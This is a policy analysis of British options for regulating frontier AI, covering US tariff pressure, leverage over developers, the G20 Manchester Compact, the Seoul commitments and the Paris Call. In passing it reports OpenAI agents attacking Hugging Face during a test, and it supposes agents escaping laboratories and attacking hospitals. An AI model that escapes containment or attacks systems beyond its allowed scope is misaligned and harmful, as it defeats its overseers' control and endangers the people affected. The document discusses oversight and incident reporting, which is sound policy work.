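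The Digital Services Tax is a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces make from British users. American officials said this summer that their threat of 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes was "not a bluff" (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). The Burnham government said it was willing to discuss the tax. It had been anxious about American opinion from the start. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats told Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026).

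Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in September, letting Americans sue foreign regulators over orders that restrict their speech. Neither had passed by late October. A British order about a model's hacking ability might not count as censorship under either bill, but a developer's lawyers would probably argue that it does.

These disputes concern taxes and online speech, so they are indirect evidence about an AI safety law. Ministers can reasonably argue that Washington would treat compulsory testing in the same way, and that it can also stop American companies from giving AISI their models. Supporters of a law can point out that Britain introduced its digital tax in 2020 and has kept it despite tariff threats from both Trump administrations. The terms of any final technology deal would help to decide between these views,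 because a promise not to regulate American AI models would show that the pressure had worked.

### Britain's leverage

Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is true in law, but its practical effect depends on what developers would lose by refusing those terms.

Britain has only about 3% of the world's economy, so its market is valuable but not essential to foreign developers. They would find it much harder to refuse joint rules with the EU, though Britain would give up some freedom to design its own.

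Google DeepMind's London base gives Britain more direct power. A regulator could inspect its offices, demand documents and question its staff without help from an American court. Google could move the work, but it would risk losing researchers who wanted to stay in London. Britain has much less of this power over Google's rivals, and the government also wants to keep Google DeepMind's jobs in London.

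Once built, data centres are harder to move than researchers. Ministers could make safety conditions part of the help they offer with planning and electricity, and a regulator could seize equipment to pay a fine. But Britain is competing for this investment, and the abandoned pledges show that a company can withdraw before construction begins. Many developers also rent their computers, so the equipment may belong to someone else.

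Public contracts may be the most practical way to put pressure on foreign developers. The government could refuse to buy any new model that AISI had not tested, and it could start without passing a law or settling a dispute over jurisdiction. Hospitals, schools and departments are large customers, and a developer that did not meet the condition would lose sales to one that did. Refusing to buy would do the most damage where the government uses frontier models to find flaws in its own systems, so the policy would need exceptions for cyber defence.

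AISI's expertise gives developers a reason to cooperate, since they get skilled testing from people who also know about national security threats. But threatening to stop testing a company's models would put little pressure on the company, which could still go to the American testing centre, CAISI. Britain would also know less about the models if AISI carried out the threat.

### Risks that a ban on sale would miss

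Even if the big American developers complied fully, a ban on sale would leave open-weight models largely unaffected, because someone who downloads a free model may not be buying anything. The attackers the NCSC described in November were already using open-weight models.

A British ban could temporarily increase cyber risk if attackers abroad got a powerful closed model before British defenders did. The law could reduce this risk by letting essential services use a model while AISI was still testing it.

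A simple ban on sales in Britain would also not cover a developer's internal use of its models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so barring OpenAI from selling those models in Britain would not have prevented the attack. Under such a ban, a company could still sell Britain a safer model while keeping its most dangerous one unreleased and using it to build a successor.

Supporters of a law have a better answer to this objection than to the one about open weights. Britain could make access to its market depend on how a company behaves in its laboratories. The medicines regulator already inspects foreign factories that supply British patients. An AI law could likewise require any company selling here to contain its experimental models and report escapes, even for models it did not plan to sell. The company might decide that the British market was not worth these obligations,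 and a regulator in London would find it hard to check what the company told it. But a report of an escape could help the NCSC warn possible victims even if Britain had no power over the laboratory.

The benefit of a law depends on where serious incidents come from. The NCSC could publish how many AI-enabled attacks involved open-weight models, resold access to closed ones, or agents that had escaped from a developer. A British testing law would have little effect if nearly all of them involved open-weight models. If many came from closed models or escaped agents, there would be a much stronger case for making sales conditional on a developer's safeguards and internal controls.

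## Whether an international agreement can do the work

An agreement among the countries where developers train their models could cover much of what a British law would miss, including tests inside American laboratories and the release of Chinese open-weight models. Ministers have therefore put the Manchester Compact ahead of a frontier AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Judging by earlier agreements, the Compact could produce common test methods and faster warnings about incidents but probably won't produce enforceable limits by the end of 2027. Very little in the Compact requires Britain to delay its own rules.

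### What Britain has proposed

Burnham first offered in September to broker a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. On 30 November Burnham named the plan and set out four guardrails. Each is only about a sentence long, and most of the difficult decisions are still to come.

| Guardrail | What negotiators would have to settle |
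| --- | --- |
| Human control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Whether developers must be able to stop a model during training, and who decides that control has failed |
| Openness: developers share what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, how fast to report it, and to which governments |
| Independent checks: outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses and pays the experts, and what they may see |
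| Beneficial use: AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Whether this restricts the release of open-weight models |

The Prime Minister's Office did not say which body would verify compliance, what the consequences would be for breaking the terms, or whether the Compact would be legally binding. The G20 is poorly equipped to fill these gaps because it has no court or permanent secretariat, and its leaders normally issue unenforceable declarations by consensus. A treaty would need a separate text, which each country would then have to ratify.

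*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or loosely defined principles. It recommended a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. National testing institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Burnham has not proposed anything this strong.

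A G20 promise can gain legal force if members write it into their own laws. In 2021 G20 leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, and Britain legislated for it two years later. The United States did not, and later won an exemption from the main rules for American companies. An AI agreement could similarly end up exempting the largest developers.

The first practical step is a set of new international technical standards, details of which AISI is to publish "for discussion" before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. A standard might describe how to test whether a model can break into a network without help, so that results from London and Tokyo can be compared. How much hacking ability is too much would remain a political choice.

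The United States will hand over the presidency in Miami, and Burnham told MPs that Britain would then start to convene other countries. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reported that the leaders' summit is due in Manchester in November 2027 and warned that the prime minister's timeline "could shift dramatically".

### What became of the Seoul promises

The closest precedent for the guardrails is the set of commitments that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which four more joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

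METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so eight of the 20 had apparently not kept even the simplest promise, which was to publish one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally had not set numerical limits on risk or specified the abilities that would make them pause development. The criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. But thresholds were central to the Seoul commitments, and most companies left them vague.

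After Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments because it did not publish safety information until weeks after the model became available. According to Time magazine, the company gave the model to AISI after the release. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody could settle the dispute because the Seoul text did not appoint anyone to decide who was right. The Compact will have the same problem unless it names somebody to judge whether companies have kept their commitments.

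The commitments did have a lasting effect. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 now call for large developers to have frameworks of this kind, and it was easier to turn the practice into a legal duty because companies had already written them.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit. The summit produced none, and governments still have no shared thresholds.

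### Paris, Delhi and the Council of Europe

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported. The British government thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and contained too little on national security, while Vice-President JD Vance objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the summit was about signalling commitment to accelerating AI, and that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned.

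India's summit in February 2026 attracted wider support. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, probably partly because it required little of them. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Leading developers separately promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. These promises are useful but have little to do with loss of control.

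The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, with Britain, the EU and the United States among the first to sign. The treaty requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but gives them more choice over how to deal with private companies. Countries need not apply it to national security, and it largely exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. Its parties monitor one another through a conference rather than a court. Ratifying it would help with some of the everyday harms that concern the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but would do little about an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory.

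The network of national testing institutes has attracted less attention than the summits but may be more useful. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, launched it in November 2024. They have tested models together and found that small differences in method, such as how many attempts a model gets, can change the results. AISI's standards could fix this kind of problem. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain. The United States has remained a member under President Trump, who has rejected most other international work on AI governance. China is not a member, and the network cannot make a developer provide a model for testing.

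### Did Britain sign the Paris Call?

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting he hosted for about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) both listed six signatory countries, and Britain was not among them. The Canadian publication also said the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

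The list published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Britain therefore very probably signed, after the first lists had gone out. Burnham joined the discussion, but the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention a signature.

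The Paris Call is more detailed than the four guardrails. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to share timely information on serious incidents. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists verification among its urgent priorities, while the Canadian version does not use the word.

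However, the Call sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but by 10 November Google, Meta, the United States and China had not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussion.

The declaration has no legal force, but ministers would find it hard to keep two of its promises without making changes at home. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards, overseen by "competent national authorities", but no British authority has power over frontier developers. Governments also commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels for warning about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The business committee wants a law to fill a gap in similar protections in Britain.

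### The United States, China, the EU and the UN

This year the G20 took a position on AI that conflicts with the global rules Burnham wants. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and in their statement of 2 September they called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies. Every member, including Britain, China and the EU, backed the accompanying American principles. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes these as favouring existing regulators and rules about demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham went to the UN three weeks later to press for global rules, which Trump rejects.

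The September statement leaves Britain some room to seek an international agreement. It allows new regulation for problems that existing frameworks cannot address, and loss of control is plausibly one of them. It also encourages members to advance the science of measuring AI, which fits AISI's standards well. An agreement on test methods would be consistent with what the United States has already signed, but an international inspectorate would not.

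Trump's remarks on regulating AI have been mixed. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Burnham borrowed the word for his principles and credited Trump with it in front of MPs. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He might accept a short statement that humans should stay in control, but compulsory inspection of American laboratories looks very unlikely.

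The G20 works by consensus, so a single member can keep a sentence out of its declaration, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. But in 2025 the leaders meeting in Johannesburg adopted a declaration with passages on AI without the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Britain could also get round a veto by gathering a smaller group, an idea reflected in the headline of Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, which translates as "coalition of the willing". Several Paris signatories would be natural members. One of them, Norway, signed a joint statement with Britain on AI security and international governance on 12 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

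A coalition without the United States or China would lack authority over most of the companies that matter. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, thinks Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries on board. At the G7 in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead called for a coalition led by the United States, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. That coalition would cover the strongest models but leave out China, and with it many of the open-weight models that attackers can use.

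China signs international declarations on AI more readily than the United States does. It also wants to shape international AI institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China might welcome the Compact in principle but resist outside checks on its laboratories, as the United States would. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two governments moved further apart this year.

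The EU should be the easiest of the three to persuade, because it already has binding rules for the most capable models. It will probably worry that a weak global text would give developers an argument against its stricter rules. Britain could avoid this by presenting the Compact as a minimum.

The UN offers a wider forum. On 23 November its secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline falls in the same month as the Manchester summit. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. The United States is unlikely to support UN oversight, since in February it voted against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The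 UN could still help by including countries that are outside the G20 and have no testing institute.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to putting the Compact first is that it leaves people in Britain without protection while diplomats negotiate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not passed a year after its introduction. If ministers waited for Manchester and an AI bill then took as long, it would not become law before the end of 2028.

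At the rate AISI measured in 2025, the length of cyber task that AI models could complete alone would nearly triple before the Manchester summit and grow about eightfold by the end of 2028. Attackers are already using AI. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that Byrne published.

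If ministers wait for clearer evidence of danger, it may come too late. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported that AISI's letter warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing have become too serious. If so, Britain could spend 2027 negotiating and get a strong agreement only after the harm it was meant to prevent had occurred.

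The government replies that rules in one country leave the risk in place. That argument is strong for training and open weights, but much weaker for measures that protect Britain whatever other countries do, such as reporting an escaped agent to the NCSC or protecting an engineer in London who reports a danger. Those measures would be worth having even if the Compact failed.

### Negotiating and legislating together

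Countries often legislate and negotiate at the same time. The EU finished its AI Act in 2024 while helping to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention. Britain is similarly amending its cyber bill while it prepares for the G20.

Incident reporting is the best place to start. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to report serious escapes and attacks, and leave the details to regulations that ministers could later align with an international format. Developers would have little reason to withhold a model from Britain because of this duty, since several promised in Paris to share this information and OpenAI has asked California to widen its own reporting law. Adopting the rule first would also put Britain in a better position to ask other countries to do the same.

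Compulsory testing before release is riskier, because a dispute over it could damage the talks with Washington and cause AISI to lose its early access. Ministers could reasonably postpone it for a few months to see whether the United States will accept common standards. They would need to set a date for deciding, or the negotiations could become an excuse for permanent delay.

Some of the preparation can be done without a law or a summit. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones", along with networks of experts who already know one another when an emergency begins. Britain could try to set up a back-channel with Washington and Beijing in 2027 even if the three governments agreed on nothing else. If an AI agent escaped in one country and began attacking hospitals in another, officials would then know whom to call.

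Limits on recursive self-improvement depend almost entirely on an international agreement. Most research on self-improvement would take place outside Britain, and a company that slowed down would want assurance that its competitors had done the same. Providing that assurance would require a way to check computing use inside American and Chinese data centres, which neither government has agreed to.
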